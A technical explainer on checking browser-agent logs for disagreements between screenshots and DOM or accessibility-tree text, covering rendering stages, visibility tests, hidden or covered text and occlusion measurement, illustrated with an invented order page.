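# Automated consistency checks between rendered pixels and structured page text

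## The two records of a page and the ways they can differ

A browser agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that operates web pages on a person's behalf. In each step, it observes the page, chooses an action such as a click, performs it and observes the page again. Developers log these steps so they can check later what the agent did, and the log can hold two records of the page for each step. The pixel record is a screenshot or video frame, and the structured record is the text and element data saved for the same moment. The structured record comes from either the DOM (Document Object Model) or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the live tree of page elements that the browser builds from HTML and that scripts then change. The accessibility tree is a reduced tree of roles, names and states that the browser gives to screen readers and other assistive software.

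The two records usually agree. When they don't, a person who reads only one can misunderstand what was on the page, and an agent that used only one may have acted on a similar mistake. An automated consistency check compares the records and flags elements or regions where they disagree. Some checks calculate from styles and geometry whether anyone could have seen an element. Others run optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns an image of text into characters) on the screenshot and compare the result with the page text. Still others compare two images or give both records to a model that reads images as well as text. All of these methods need a definition of disagreement, which starts with how a browser turns a page into pixels.

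The example throughout is an invented order page. A shopper, or an agent acting for one, has reached the last screen of a purchase, and the log for that step contains the following.

| Element | DOM | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Order total | "$49.00" | "$59.00" |
| Fine print | "This order renews every month until you cancel." | The same sentence at 5% opacity, very nearly invisible |
| Delivery date | "Arrives Friday 16 October" | A cookie banner lies over it |
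| Payment button | Text "Pay now", aria-label "Submit order" | "Pay now" |
| Price chart | A canvas element with no text in it | A line chart with dates and prices |

A page's author uses the aria-label attribute to name an element for assistive software. A canvas is a blank rectangle on which a script draws directly.

### From HTML to pixels

The browser's main thread parses the HTML into the DOM and runs the page's scripts, which can rewrite the DOM at any time. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* lists the twelve stages that follow in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome: animate, style, layout, pre-paint, scroll, paint, commit, layerize, raster, activate, aggregate and draw.

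The order total starts as a text node in the DOM and then passes through these stages. The animate stage updates styles that change on a declared timeline. Style applies the page's CSS, its rules for appearance, and gives every element its computed styles, such as the fine print's 5% opacity. Layout calculates each element's size and position. Pre-paint computes property trees and discards outdated drawing data, and the scroll stage updates the scroll position. Paint then produces a display list, which is a set of drawing instructions. The browser draws elements in a sequence called the paint order, which determines which elements appear on top. It draws the cookie banner after the delivery date, so the banner hides the date.

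The browser produces pixels only in the stages that follow. The commit stage copies the property trees and the display list to a second thread, the compositor. The layerize stage breaks the list into layers that the browser can draw and animate independently. The raster stage turns the drawing instructions and any encoded images into tiles of pixels on the graphics processor. The activate stage then assembles a frame that specifies where the tiles go and which visual effects to apply. A separate process called Viz combines the frames from the page, any pages embedded in it and the browser's toolbar, and draws the result.

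A plain DOM dump records the page at the start of this process. It contains the page's words whether or not they reach the screen, and nothing about size, position or covering. Fuller dumps exist because the engine keeps several more trees between the DOM and the pixels; Chrome for Developers' *RenderingNG deep-dive* names a style tree, a layout tree and a paint property tree. Chromium's interface for developer tools has a command, captureSnapshot, that returns the DOM nodes along with data computed after layout: the bounding box of each element, the text as laid out, and a box for each run of characters. The caller has to list the computed styles it wants and request paint order separately. If a snapshot is saved without the opacity property, a later check of the logs cannot detect from the structure that the fine print was at 5% opacity.

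According to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, the engine queues changes and processes them into the accessibility tree once layout is complete, in parallel with the graphics work. It then pushes the updated nodes to a cached copy in the browser process, so a logger that reads this copy gets the state as of the last push. Servo's *Generating accessibility trees for web content* describes a similar arrangement, in which the Servo engine updates the tree as part of recalculating the layout and blocks DOM changes while it does so.

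The accessibility tree that Chromium exposes to assistive software is also selective. It leaves out elements hidden with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, subtrees marked `aria-hidden`, anything inert, and much uninteresting material such as whitespace and bare `span` tags. An element with keyboard focus stays in regardless. Low opacity and being covered by something else are not among the common reasons for exclusion, so the fine print and the delivery date on the order page would normally remain in the tree, despite its reputation for being closer to what people perceive.

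The screenshot comes from the end of the rendering process. Automation tools control the browser through the Chrome DevTools protocol. According to React Native's reference for that protocol, the screenshot command by default captures from the drawing surface and includes only the viewport, the part of the page that fits in the window.

A logger issues at least two commands, and the browser may do a lot of work between them. The capture gap is the time between saving the structured record of a step and saving its pixel record. Even a very short gap can let the two records differ, because the parts of the browser are not synchronized. Harrelson traces a script's change to the DOM through fifteen hand-offs before the new pixels appear, so the DOM is briefly ahead of the screen. Scrolling and some animations run entirely on the compositor thread, so pixels can move while the main thread is busy.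 Separate code decodes video frames and adds them near the end of the rendering process, and words that appear in a video never pass through the DOM as text.

### Five kinds of difference

To distinguish the ways the two records can differ, let S(f, t) be the value that the page's structure gives for a field f at time t, and P(f, t) the value that a person could read on the screen at that time. The log contains S(f, t₁) and P(f, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the capture times. The capture gap is the time between them.

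Structure-only text has a value in S and none in P. The fine print and the covered delivery date are examples. Ordinary examples include text below the edge of the window, text in hidden panels, and the contents of template elements, which captureSnapshot includes but the browser does not display until a script copies them into the page. This is by far the most common kind of difference in any raw DOM dump, if only because most pages are longer than a window.

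Pixel-only text appears on the screen but not in the structured record. The labels on the price chart exist only as drawn shapes, as do words inside photographs and videos. The amount of pixel-only text depends on which structured record is used. Text that the page's author has marked aria-hidden is on the screen and in the DOM but missing from the accessibility tree. Text that a stylesheet generates before or after an element (a CSS pseudo-element) is missing from a dump of the HTML, but Chromium keeps it in the accessibility tree. A payment form that another company's server supplies usually sits in an iframe, a page embedded in the page, and a dump of the outer document contains none of its text. Chromium builds a separate accessibility tree for each such frame and joins them only in the browser process.

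The records have conflicting values when both contain a value for the same field at the same time and S(f, t) ≠ P(f, t). Form fields routinely cause this. If a quantity box starts with the value 1 in the HTML and the shopper types 3, the screen shows 3 but the attribute in the markup remains 1. Chromium's snapshot format therefore stores an input's current text separately from its attributes, and a log that keeps only the markup loses the current text. Less common causes include a stylesheet that hides an element's own text and displays another string in its place, and a font that draws one character with the shape of another.

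A snapshot can be stale even when nothing about the page is unusual. The structure was right when the logger saved it, so S(f, t₁) = P(f, t₁), but the field changed before the screenshot, so P(f, t₂) ≠ S(f, t₁). This often happens with share prices, clocks, countdowns and unread-message counters. A logger that takes the screenshot first can instead save a DOM that is newer than the picture.

The difference in the order total could be a case of conflicting values or of a stale snapshot. The page may have displayed $59.00 while the DOM held $49.00 the whole time, or a script may have added $10 for shipping between the two captures. The recorded strings are the same either way, so a check that has only the two records can correctly report a mismatch but not its cause. Telling the two cases apart would require more evidence, such as a second reading of the DOM after the screenshot.

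The payment button is an instance of a name mismatch, in which an element's accessible name differs from its visible label. This one can exist with no capture gap and no hidden text, because browsers compute the name by a published procedure, set out in W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2024), that can pass over the visible words. (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, writes the web's technical standards.) University of Illinois' *Accessible Name Calculation* (2020) gives the order of precedence in simplified form:

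1. aria-labelledby, which points to another element whose text serves as the name
2. aria-label
3. an enclosing label element
4. a legend element, for groups of controls
5. the element's own text content
6. the title attribute

On the order page, the button's aria-label takes precedence over its text content. The accessibility tree therefore lists the button as "Submit order", and "Pay now" may not appear as its name. A DOM dump contains both strings.

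Accessibility standards treat a mismatch between a control's visible text and its accessible name, which software reads, as a fault. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains the requirement that the name contain the visible text, mainly so that people who operate a computer by voice can speak the words they see. Under W3C's draft test rule, *Visible label is part of accessible name*, a page with any failed outcome does not meet the requirement. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, gives the example of a link whose image reads "Next" and whose alternative text is "Continue". The words are arguably equivalent, but a voice user who says "Next" cannot activate the link.

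### Material and harmless differences

A check that flagged every difference in these five classes would overwhelm its user with flags for differences that mislead nobody. For example, a stylesheet may display "Total" as "TOTAL", or a screenshot may stop above a footer that the DOM contains. A disagreement is material if it would change what a reader believes about the page's content or state. A false positive is a flag where there is no material disagreement, and a miss is a material disagreement without a flag.

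One way to apply the definition is to imagine two readers, one with only the structured record and the other with only the screenshot, and ask both what the page offers, at what price, and what state the page is in. The disagreement is material if their answers conflict or if one reader lacks something that the other would act on. The order total is clearly material because one reader expects to pay ten dollars less. The fine print is also material, since only one reader knows that the order renews. The chart is material to somebody judging the price but not to somebody checking the delivery address. The button is a borderline case. Both readers will think that it completes the purchase, but "Pay now" implies an immediate charge in a way that "Submit order" does not.

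The two records of a password field can differ, usually without conflicting. A DOM snapshot can hold the typed characters while the screen shows a row of dots, but a reader of either record would conclude that the field contains a password. The difference matters if the screen shows dots and the saved value is empty, or if the screen shows an empty field and the snapshot holds a value.

A placeholder is the pale hint inside an empty field, such as "Name on card". HTML stores it in a separate attribute and leaves the field's value as an empty string, so a comparison of field values with screen text finds words in the pixels that seem to have no source. This is harmless as long as the hint looks like a hint. But if a quantity box has the placeholder "1", the shopper appears in the screenshot to have ordered one item, when the structure shows that they have entered nothing. This is a material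 disagreement about the state of the page, even though the digit is present in both records.

Ellipsis truncation shortens the displayed text to fit its box but leaves the DOM text whole. This is harmless for a product name, but it can hide a condition that matters. For example, the DOM may read "Free returns within 30 days, less a $15 fee" while a narrow column shows "Free returns within 30 days…". A string similarity test will give the pair a high score because the visible text matches the start of the DOM text, but a reader of the pixels and a reader of the DOM text will disagree about whether returns are free.

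Text in a closed menu is the most common of these cases. Assistive software does not receive the text while CSS hides it, but Chromium keeps hidden menu elements in its internal accessibility tree to help it generate events when they open. A dump of that tree can therefore include them. A reader of the screenshot sees the menu's button and knows that there are choices behind it. The difference is harmless if the structured record also shows that the menu is closed, but a flat text dump may have lost that information. If the dump lists "Standard delivery, free" beside "Express delivery, $12" without marking which one the shopper selected, there is no basis for either a flag or a clean result. Checks need a third result, "undecided", for when their data prove neither agreement nor disagreement.

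Dots, an ellipsis and a menu button are visible signs that there is more content than the screen shows, and people know how to read them. Nothing on the screen indicates that the cookie banner covers a delivery date, or that text at 5% opacity is there. The presence of a visible sign is a better guide to whether a difference is material than the amount of text that differs, though it does not settle every case, as the returns fee shows.

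### How often the records differ

A crawler that searches for differences needs a rule it can apply to strings. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a containment rule for labels. A visible text a and a label b differ materially if neither n(a) nor n(b) contains the other, where n(a) is the string a after normalisation. Under this rule, "Pay now" diverges from "Submit order" but not from "Pay now, total $59.00". This is sensible because page authors often lengthen a label to describe the control better.

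The containment rule is looser than W3C's requirement, under which the name must contain the visible text but not the reverse. A button that shows "Pay now" and has the name "Pay" fails the W3C requirement but passes the containment rule. The rule can also misjudge whether a difference would change what a reader believes. It would count WebAIM's "Next" and "Continue" as a material difference and, if applied to lower-case characters, would treat the difference between "Available" and "Unavailable" as harmless because the longer word contains the shorter one. Matching whole words would fix that pair but not "Accept" and "Do not accept".

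For the crawl, Zhang and colleagues used Selenium, a tool for controlling browsers by script, to visit 38 live production websites. They rendered each page unedited in a window of fixed size and saved the DOM and a screenshot of the same viewport. The crawler looked for visible elements whose aria-label or title attribute failed the containment test against the rendered text. For stale snapshots, it saved the DOM, let the page run for a fixed delay, took the screenshot, and kept the elements whose saved text differed from the text on the screen. After filters for visibility, minimum text length and position in the viewport, the pool contained 225 divergences: 55 from aria-labels, 105 from titles and 65 from stale snapshots. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test which record models rely on, and models tended to make far more errors on the stale snapshots than on the labels.

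The 225 cases show that such differences occur on ordinary websites without anybody's intervention. They cannot be turned into a rate because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many elements the crawler examined, and the average of about six per site could hide a few sites with dozens. Nearly half of the cases are title attributes, which come last in the order of precedence for accessible names and which most visitors see only as a tooltip. The stale cases depend on a deliberate delay in the crawler, and a logger with a shorter gap between captures would collect fewer of them from the same pages. The crawler also did not search for covered text, near-transparent text or words on a canvas, so it could not have found three of the five elements on the order page.

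*Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022) provides mismatch rates for Android apps. Its dataset, CLAY, is built from Rico, an older public collection of some 72,000 Android screenshots, each with its view hierarchy, Android's counterpart of the DOM. Fifteen crowd workers spent 1,577 hours going through 59,555 screens. They gave each node of the hierarchy a type, or marked it invalid if its bounding box did not correspond to a valid object on the screenshot. They found at least one invalid node on 22,273 screens, or 37.4%. Li and colleagues put the ratio of invalid to valid nodes at about 1 to 8, or roughly 11% of all nodes. Zhang and colleagues' account of the dataset gives a more exact figure of 10.6%.

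Those two percentages imply that invalid nodes cluster. Screens average 23 nodes each, so if one node in nine were invalid and these were spread at random, about 93% of screens would contain at least one (1 − (8/9)²³). The workers found them on only 37.4%, so the affected screens must average about seven each. This is probably because a single cause spoils many nodes together, such as a hierarchy saved a moment too early or a dialog that greys out everything behind it. A checker for session logs should produce the same pattern, with no flags on most steps and many flags from one event on a few.

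But "invalid" is a broader class than structure-only text. It includes nodes with no visible counterpart, boxes that only partly cover their object, and greyed-out background objects that a person can see but not press. Zhang and colleagues had people re-examine a selection of the nodes that CLAY marks as invalid or background, and many were visible on the screen. Other choices lower the figure. Before labelling began, Li and colleagues removed nodes that Android reported as invisible, along with very small nodes, blank nodes and empty containers, and cropped partly covered boxes to their visible portion, so a raw hierarchy would have contained more invalid nodes.

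The boundary between valid and invalid nodes was also hard to define. Li and colleagues trained an image model to find invalid nodes, then inspected 100 valid nodes it had wrongly rejected and 100 invalid nodes it had wrongly accepted. Slightly shifted or loose boxes accounted for 47 of the wrong rejections and 54 of the wrong acceptances. The labelling guideline did not specify how much misalignment a valid object may have, and a stricter or more lenient reading would have changed the 37.4% figure.

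Rico also dates from 2017, so its apps are at least nine years out of date. They are phone apps, whose trees and layouts differ from those of the web pages a browser agent visits. The CLAY labels cover only nodes that exist in the hierarchy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a screen may also show objects the hierarchy lacks, but they did not count them. So neither source gives a frequency for pixel-only text or a rate per step for a browser agent. Anyone who runs checks over session logs would have to measure these on their own labelled sample.

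## Testing visibility from styles and geometry

A check can often find structure-only text without opening the screenshot. It uses an element's styles and layout to determine whether the browser could have drawn the element inside the captured area. The result is the element's computed visibility.

Computed visibility narrows the search for material disagreements and indicates which page text should appear in the screenshot when the two are later compared. A result of "hidden" is not enough to raise a flag, because some hidden text, such as the text in a closed menu, misleads nobody.

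### Eight ways to hide text

`display: none` removes an element and everything inside it from the layout, so the browser gives them no boxes. `display: contents` removes only the element's own box, and its text and children still appear, so an element without a box can have text on the screen.

An element with `visibility: hidden` keeps its space in the layout but isn't drawn. Its descendants inherit the value but can override it, so a visible price can sit inside a hidden container. A check therefore has to read this property on the element that directly holds the text.

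An element's opacity also fades everything inside it, but its descendants do not inherit the value. The text's effective opacity is therefore the product o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ of the opacities of its element and all that element's ancestors. If the order page's fine print has an opacity of 0.1 and the section around it has 0.5, the effective opacity is 0.05, and 95% of the colour at each letter comes from whatever lies behind it. A check that read only the fine print's own style would find 0.1, or 1 if a wrapper had an opacity of 0.05 and the fine print had none set.

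Scripts measure an element's size with getBoundingClientRect(). According to W3C's *CSSOM View Module Level 1*, it returns the smallest rectangle that encloses the element's boxes, or all zeros if there are none. Zero size suggests that the element is hidden but doesn't prove it. Text can spill out of a box with no height, so zero size reliably hides text only when the element also clips its overflow. Atkins adds in the CSS working group's discussion that an outline or a shadow around a 0×0 element is still visible.

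Clipping takes more work because the rectangle from getBoundingClientRect() ignores it. The check has to intersect the element's rectangle R with the clipping area of each ancestor that clips it, C₁ to Cₙ, and then with the window W:

visible fraction = area(R ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ∩ W) / area(R)

If a panel shows only the top 10 pixels of a note 40 pixels tall, the note's visible fraction is 0.25. Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* describes accessibility code that clips bounding boxes by their ancestors by default. Choosing the ancestors is the hard part, since some of them may not clip an absolutely positioned element. According to a comment in the source code of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, WebKit's overflow test ignores scroll position and the container that the element overflows.

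The same formula covers position, because text outside the window has a visible fraction of zero. The screenshot therefore omits both a footer that the shopper could scroll to and a sentence placed 1,000 pixels to the left of the page, where scrolling can't reach. The footer is ordinary, while the unreachable sentence deserves a closer look. However, web authors also use off-screen text legitimately to give instructions to people who use screen readers.

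W3C's *CSS Containment Module Level 2* defines the `content-visibility` property, which lets the browser skip layout and painting for an element's contents. The browser always skips them when the value is `hidden`, and can skip them while they are off screen when the value is `auto`. The element's own background and border still appear.

Text can also have the same colour as its background. A style check compares the text's `color` with the background colour, but most elements have a transparent background, so the check must search the ancestors until it finds an opaque one. This easily detects white text in a white panel. If the text lies over a photograph, a gradient or an element that isn't an ancestor, the check should return "undecided" because the styles don't give a single background colour.

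### What browsers and testing tools mean by visible

Few ready-made tests apply all eight conditions. The browser's own method, checkVisibility(), has been in all major browsers since March 2024, according to WebDX's *checkVisibility()*. The editor's draft from W3C gives these steps:

1. If the element has no box, return false.
2. If an ancestor has `content-visibility: hidden`, return false.
3. If the caller turned on the opacity option, and the element or an ancestor has an opacity of 0, return false.
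4. If the caller turned on the visibility option, and the CSS visibility property makes the element invisible, return false.
5. If the caller turned on the option for `content-visibility: auto`, and an ancestor is skipping its contents for that reason, return false.
6. Otherwise, return true.

The method ignores size, clipping, the window and colour. Halpert (2022) found that it still returned true for an element with zero width and height, `visibility: hidden` and `content-visibility: hidden`. Arhar, who worked on the feature for Chrome, explained that the method ignores size and tests the visibility property only on request, and that `content-visibility: hidden` hides an element's children but not the element itself.

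Browser testing tools have their own definitions of visibility. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* counts an element as visible if it has a non-empty bounding box and its computed style is not `visibility: hidden`, so an element at zero opacity passes. Puppeteer's *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* gives nearly the same rule. WebdriverIO counts a zero-opacity element as not visible because, according to its *isDisplayed* page, it calls `checkVisibility()` with all three options on.

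Selenium's isDisplayed is more elaborate. The Automated Tester's *How Selenium Works*, by a Selenium developer, describes the procedure. The method checks for `display: none`, works out whether the browser could scroll to the element, applies special rules to a few element types such as menu options, and rejects elements with zero size or zero opacity. It then repeats the tests on each ancestor up to the document root. Selenium's code also rejects `visibility: hidden`. Engineers at Mozilla, which reuses this code in Firefox, have called the underlying concept "extremely vague and imprecise".

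The table applies the definitions to one element containing the words "Renews monthly", styled in eight ways. The last column gives the value of the element's innerText, one of the two DOM properties for extracting text.

| Style of the element | checkVisibility(), no options | checkVisibility(), all options | Playwright | Selenium | Words in its innerText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display: none` | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Yes |
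| `visibility: hidden` | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | No |
| `opacity: 0` | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Yes |
| `opacity: 0.05` | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Yes |
| Zero size, overflow clipped | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Yes |
| 1,000 pixels left of the page | Visible | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Yes |
| Below the window, reachable by scrolling | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Yes |
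| White on white | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Yes |

These disagreements arise mostly because the tools have different purposes. An early draft of W3C's WebDriver standard, which grew out of Selenium, describes its visibility test as modelling whether a user could find any way to view the element without resizing the window. Playwright checks visibility to determine whether an element is ready for an action, and tests separately whether something else would intercept a click. A consistency check only has to establish whether the text appeared in one particular screenshot. For that purpose, any "visible" result in the last five rows of the table is wrong, except perhaps at 5% opacity, where some readers might make out the text.

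In W3C's accessibility rules, *Examples of Visible* lists text positioned off the screen as not visible, whereas Playwright's own tests require an element at -1,000 pixels to count as visible. A log entry of "visible: true" is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records which test produced it.

### innerText and textContent

Many loggers save page text without an explicit visibility test and rely on one of two DOM properties. textContent returns all the text inside an element regardless of styling. innerText, as MDN's *HTMLElement* describes it, approximates what a user would get by selecting the element's contents and copying them. Suppose that the order page contained this line:

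```html
<p>Total: <span style="display:none">$49.00</span><span>$59.00</span></p>
```

The paragraph's `textContent` is "Total: $49.00$59.00" and its `innerText` is "Total: $59.00". Comparing the two is a quick way to find text hidden by `display` or `visibility`.

Calling innerText on each element separately can make hidden text look visible, because innerText returns the same string as textContent when the element itself is not being rendered. The hidden span's innerText is therefore "$49.00", and a logger that loops over every element saves the old price as if it were on the screen. The same behavior explains the "Yes" in the last column of the table's first row.

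innerText is no guide to opacity. A copy of the browsers' shared tests in Google's Cobalt project expects text at `opacity: 0` to be included. The same tests expect innerText to leave out the contents of an input box, which a person can read perfectly well. If a shopper types a delivery address into a form, the address is in the screenshot and absent from the page's innerText.

### Which way the tests err

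A visibility test can return "visible" for a hidden element or "hidden" for a visible one. In the CSS working group's discussion of the new method, a Google engineer with the handle vmpstr (2022) wrote that it would allow the first error but not the second. vmpstr called the first error a "false positive" because "visible" is the method's positive result. In a consistency check that flags text when the test returns "hidden", the first error is instead a miss, and the second is a false positive.

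The preference makes sense for the method's intended use. In the W3C Technical Architecture Group's *Element.checkVisibility review* (2022), vmpstr explained that developers would call the method before measuring an element, to avoid unnecessary layout work. A wrong "visible" there wastes one measurement, but for somebody auditing a log, the same error can conceal the renewal clause. A member of the review group objected that the method reports an element at 5% opacity as visible when people can't see it.

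The working group also considered options to test whether an element is covered by another or lies outside the window. In *Proposal*, tabatkins wrote that the preference was to leave these out until authors requested them. The adopted method does neither test, so it produces many of the errors that vmpstr was willing to accept. Browsers have added a few more errors. According to a WebKit bug report, Safari's engine returned true for a form field inside a closed `details` element (a section that expands on a click), while Firefox and Chromium returned false.

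The adopted specification does not fully keep the other half of the promise. An element with `display: contents` has no box, so step 1 returns false even when its text is in plain view:

```html
<span style="display: contents">$59.00</span>
```

A working group participant called this result unintuitive, but W3C's *What does element.checkVisibility() return for display* records that the group decided to change nothing unless somebody presented a use case. The same elements cause problems for tests based on size because their bounding box is empty, as LeaVerou complains in *getClientRects() should return a flattened list of child rects for display*. A checker can avoid both problems by measuring the text itself with a Range, a DOM object that marks out a stretch of content and has its own getBoundingClientRect().

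The method never returns false for a visible element, provided that the element does not use `display: contents` and the result is applied to that element alone. With the visibility option on, the method can correctly return false for a container while a child that overrides the `visibility` property remains on the screen. A checker that then discards the container's whole subtree loses the visible child, which is an error in the checker rather than the specification.

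The capture gap can produce the same false positive even when the test works correctly. If a logger reads the styles just as a confirmation message starts to fade in, it records an opacity of 0, but the message may be fully legible by the time of the screenshot.

### The tests on the order page

None of the ready-made tests in the table catches any of the order page's five differences. A purpose-built test that multiplies opacities catches one.

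Of these examples, a style check can catch only the fine print. Its effective opacity is 0.05, so a test for exactly 0 would treat it as visible, and the checker needs a threshold above 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1, the check would report the renewal sentence as structure-only text, and a reader would learn that the order renews. But the threshold is only a proxy for legibility. Pale grey text at full opacity can be just as hard to read, which is what contrast ratios measure.

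The delivery date has a box of normal size, full opacity and a position inside the window. It is hidden only because the cookie banner covers it, and no property of the date or its ancestors reflects that. Detecting this requires checking whether another element covers the date. The payment button is visible, and checking its two names requires a string comparison.

The order total also passes, as it should, because the element holding "$49.00" is visible by every definition here. A test that doesn't use the screenshot can't detect that the screenshot shows different digits. The canvas passes too, because it is a rectangle with a positive size in the middle of the window.

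One result out of five understates how useful the tests are, because the order page has no hidden panels, closed menus or long footer. On a real page, these account for much of the difference between a raw DOM dump and a screenshot, and removing them before comparing the text with OCR output would prevent many false positives. A checker can do this later from a log only if the logger saved the test results or their inputs. `checkVisibility()` runs only in a live page, so a checker working from a snapshot without saved results needs the bounding boxes, the scroll positions and the computed values of `display`, `visibility`, `opacity`, `overflow`, `content-visibility`, `color` and `background-color`.

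### What the tests cannot see

All these tests start from text in the structured record and check whether the browser drew it. They cannot find text that exists only in pixels, such as the labels on the price chart, or read text in an image. Knowing that an image element is fully visible and that its alternative text is accurate does not establish which words the image contains.

A stylesheet can shrink a total's own text to nothing and print another price after it with a pseudo-element rule such as `.total::after { content: "$59.00" }`. The shared browser tests in Cobalt expect innerText to omit such generated content, and a script cannot call checkVisibility() on a pseudo-element because it is not a DOM element. The script can still read the pseudo-element's computed style, which includes the `content` string. A checker that does this for each element would recover the new price, at least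 when the stylesheet gives it as plain text.

A shadow tree is a separate subtree that holds the internal parts of a web component. In closed mode, the page's scripts have no ordinary access to it, so a DOM dump made by script lacks the text inside. Chromium's captureSnapshot command works from outside the page and includes these trees. checkVisibility() can also account for some of this hidden state because it follows the flat tree, which joins the internal parts to the elements around them. Zenn's *DOMDOMタイムス#1* quotes Chrome's description of the method, which gives a closed `details` element as an example of hidden state that scripts can't read directly but the method takes into account.

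The outer page's scripts cannot access the contents of cross-origin frames, which hold pages from another site. A logger can connect to each frame separately through the browser's developer tools and test the elements there, but the results can still be wrong because an element's ancestors end at the frame's own document. If the outer page sets the whole frame to zero opacity, a payment form inside it can still pass checkVisibility() with every option on. Testim, which sells a testing tool, notes that Selenium also does not check whether the frame around an element is visible. A checker therefore has to apply the frame's own opacity, clipping and position to every element inside it.

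## Bounding boxes and occlusion

Occlusion occurs when the browser paints one element over another, covering it. To find occluded text, such as a delivery date under a cookie banner, a check has to calculate which elements overlap in the window and which of them the browser painted last.

### Measuring overlap

Four numbers describe an element's bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses it: the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges, in pixels from the top left corner of the window, with vertical positions increasing downwards. The intersection of boxes A and B has these edges:

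left = max(left of A, left of B)
top = max(top of A, top of B)
right = min(right of A, right of B)
bottom = min(bottom of A, bottom of B)

Its area is (right − left) × (bottom − top), or zero if either difference is negative. Suppose the order page fills a window 1,280 pixels wide and 800 pixels tall, with the banner along the bottom.

| Box | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
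| Delivery date | 400 | 720 | 640 | 744 | 5,760 |
| Cookie banner | 0 | 700 | 1,280 | 800 | 128,000 |
| Intersection | 400 | 720 | 640 | 744 | 5,760 |

The intersection is as large as the date's own box, so if the banner is opaque and on top, none of the date is visible. To include occlusion in the visible fraction, take V, the part of the element's box R that remains after clipping by its ancestors and the window, and subtract the boxes B₁ to Bₖ of the opaque elements painted over it:

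visible fraction = area(V − (B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ)) / area(R)

The formula uses the union of the covering boxes because adding up the separate overlaps would double-count any area that two of them share.

A high visible fraction doesn't guarantee that the important words are visible. Suppose there is no banner, but a chat button covers the part of the date's box to the right of 544 pixels. The visible fraction is 0.6, but the button hides roughly the last ten characters of "Arrives Friday 16 October", which give the date. A checker can avoid this by measuring each word separately with a Range, which would give "October" a visible fraction of zero.

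Browsers already calculate part of this. W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023) defines an interface that notifies a script when an element moves into or out of view. Each notification includes an intersectionRatio, which is the visible fraction after clipping alone. The calculation doesn't subtract anything painted on top, so the delivery date would have a ratio of 1. The slides that proposed the interface's second version, *IntersectionObserver V2*, list paint order, negative margins, out-of-flow positioning and z-index among the causes of occlusion that the first version can't detect. (A stylesheet uses z-index to move an element forwards or backwards in the stack.)

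### Finding out what lies on top

Bounding boxes alone can't determine which of two overlapping elements is on top, because their intersection is the same either way. The order of the HTML isn't enough either, since a stylesheet can place a banner from the start of the document over text near the end.

A checker can find out by hit testing, the calculation a browser uses to decide which element receives a click. Calling `elementsFromPoint(x, y)` returns a list of the elements at a point, starting with the topmost. At (520, 732), the centre of the date's box, the list would begin with the banner or something inside it, and the date would come further down. The checker repeats the call at several points, each time looking for any element above the date other than the date's own descendants.

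Hit testing can give the wrong answer because whether an element receives clicks doesn't depend on whether it is visible. If an element has the style `pointer-events: none`, clicks pass through it and `elementsFromPoint` leaves it out, even if it is opaque. The check would therefore miss a banner with this style that hid the date. If the date itself had the style, it would be absent from the list, and a checker that treated absence as occlusion would wrongly report it as covered. A transparent layer that catches clicks comes first in the list but hides nothing, so a checker also needs to read the background and opacity of whatever it finds on top. A logger could override `pointer-events` across the page during the test, but that would alter the page it is recording.

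Testing only the centre of a box can miss an element that covers part of the text. In the chat button example, the centre of the date's box is at 520 pixels and the button starts at 544, so the test would find nothing on top. A grid of points s pixels apart detects any rectangular cover that overlaps the text by at least s pixels in both directions. At a spacing of 8 pixels, the date's box needs 30 × 3 = 90 points, and a page with hundreds of pieces of text needs tens of thousands of calls.

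Hit testing also requires a live page. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* notes that a script can use hit testing to find covered elements in the top-level document, but not in another company's iframe. A script inside a payment frame can't detect whether the outer page has covered the frame.

Paint order avoids the sampling problem and can work from a log. Chromium's captureSnapshot command can give each laid-out node a number for its place in the paint order, and nodes that the browser paints together share a number. A checker can then proceed as follows:

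1. Take the box of a piece of text and clip it to its ancestors and the window.
2. Find every node that has a higher paint-order number and a box that intersects the text's box.
3. Discard the nodes that draw nothing there, such as containers with a transparent background.
4. Subtract the union of the remaining boxes and calculate the visible fraction.

If the date has paint-order number 41 and the banner that fully covers it has number 78 and an opaque white background, the date's visible fraction is zero. This result doesn't depend on the choice of sample points or on `pointer-events`.

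Step 3 is the difficult one. An element with an opaque background colour and an effective opacity of 1 certainly covers what is beneath it, except possibly at rounded corners. If the upper element is a canvas, a half-transparent panel or a picture with transparent areas, the snapshot doesn't show how much of the text remains readable, so the check should return "undecided". It should also return "undecided" when the text and the possible cover share a paint-order number. If the logger didn't save background colours and opacities, almost every overlap on the page will be undecided.

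### IntersectionObserver v2

The second version of the Intersection Observer interface makes the browser test for occlusion. Its proposers mainly wanted to prevent fraud involving iframes. A dishonest publisher can place a transparent advertisement over an attractive video, so that people trying to play the video click on the advertisement instead. Before this version, code inside the advertisement's frame could not detect this. The proposers' slides also give the example of a payment widget embedded in a shop's page.

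A script turns on the test with an option called `trackVisibility`, and each notification then includes a true or false value called `isVisible`. The browser may return false for an element that is in plain view, but it must never return true for one that is covered or visually altered. According to web.dev, `isVisible` is false in any of these cases:

- The element has a transformation other than a shift in position or a proportional enlargement.
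- The element, or one in the chain of blocks that contain it, has an effective opacity below 1.
- The element, or one in that chain, has a filter, such as a blur.
- The browser can't guarantee that nothing else on the page covers any part of the element.

An opacity of 0.99 is therefore enough to make `isVisible` false, as is a greyscale filter of 0.01%, though nobody would notice either.

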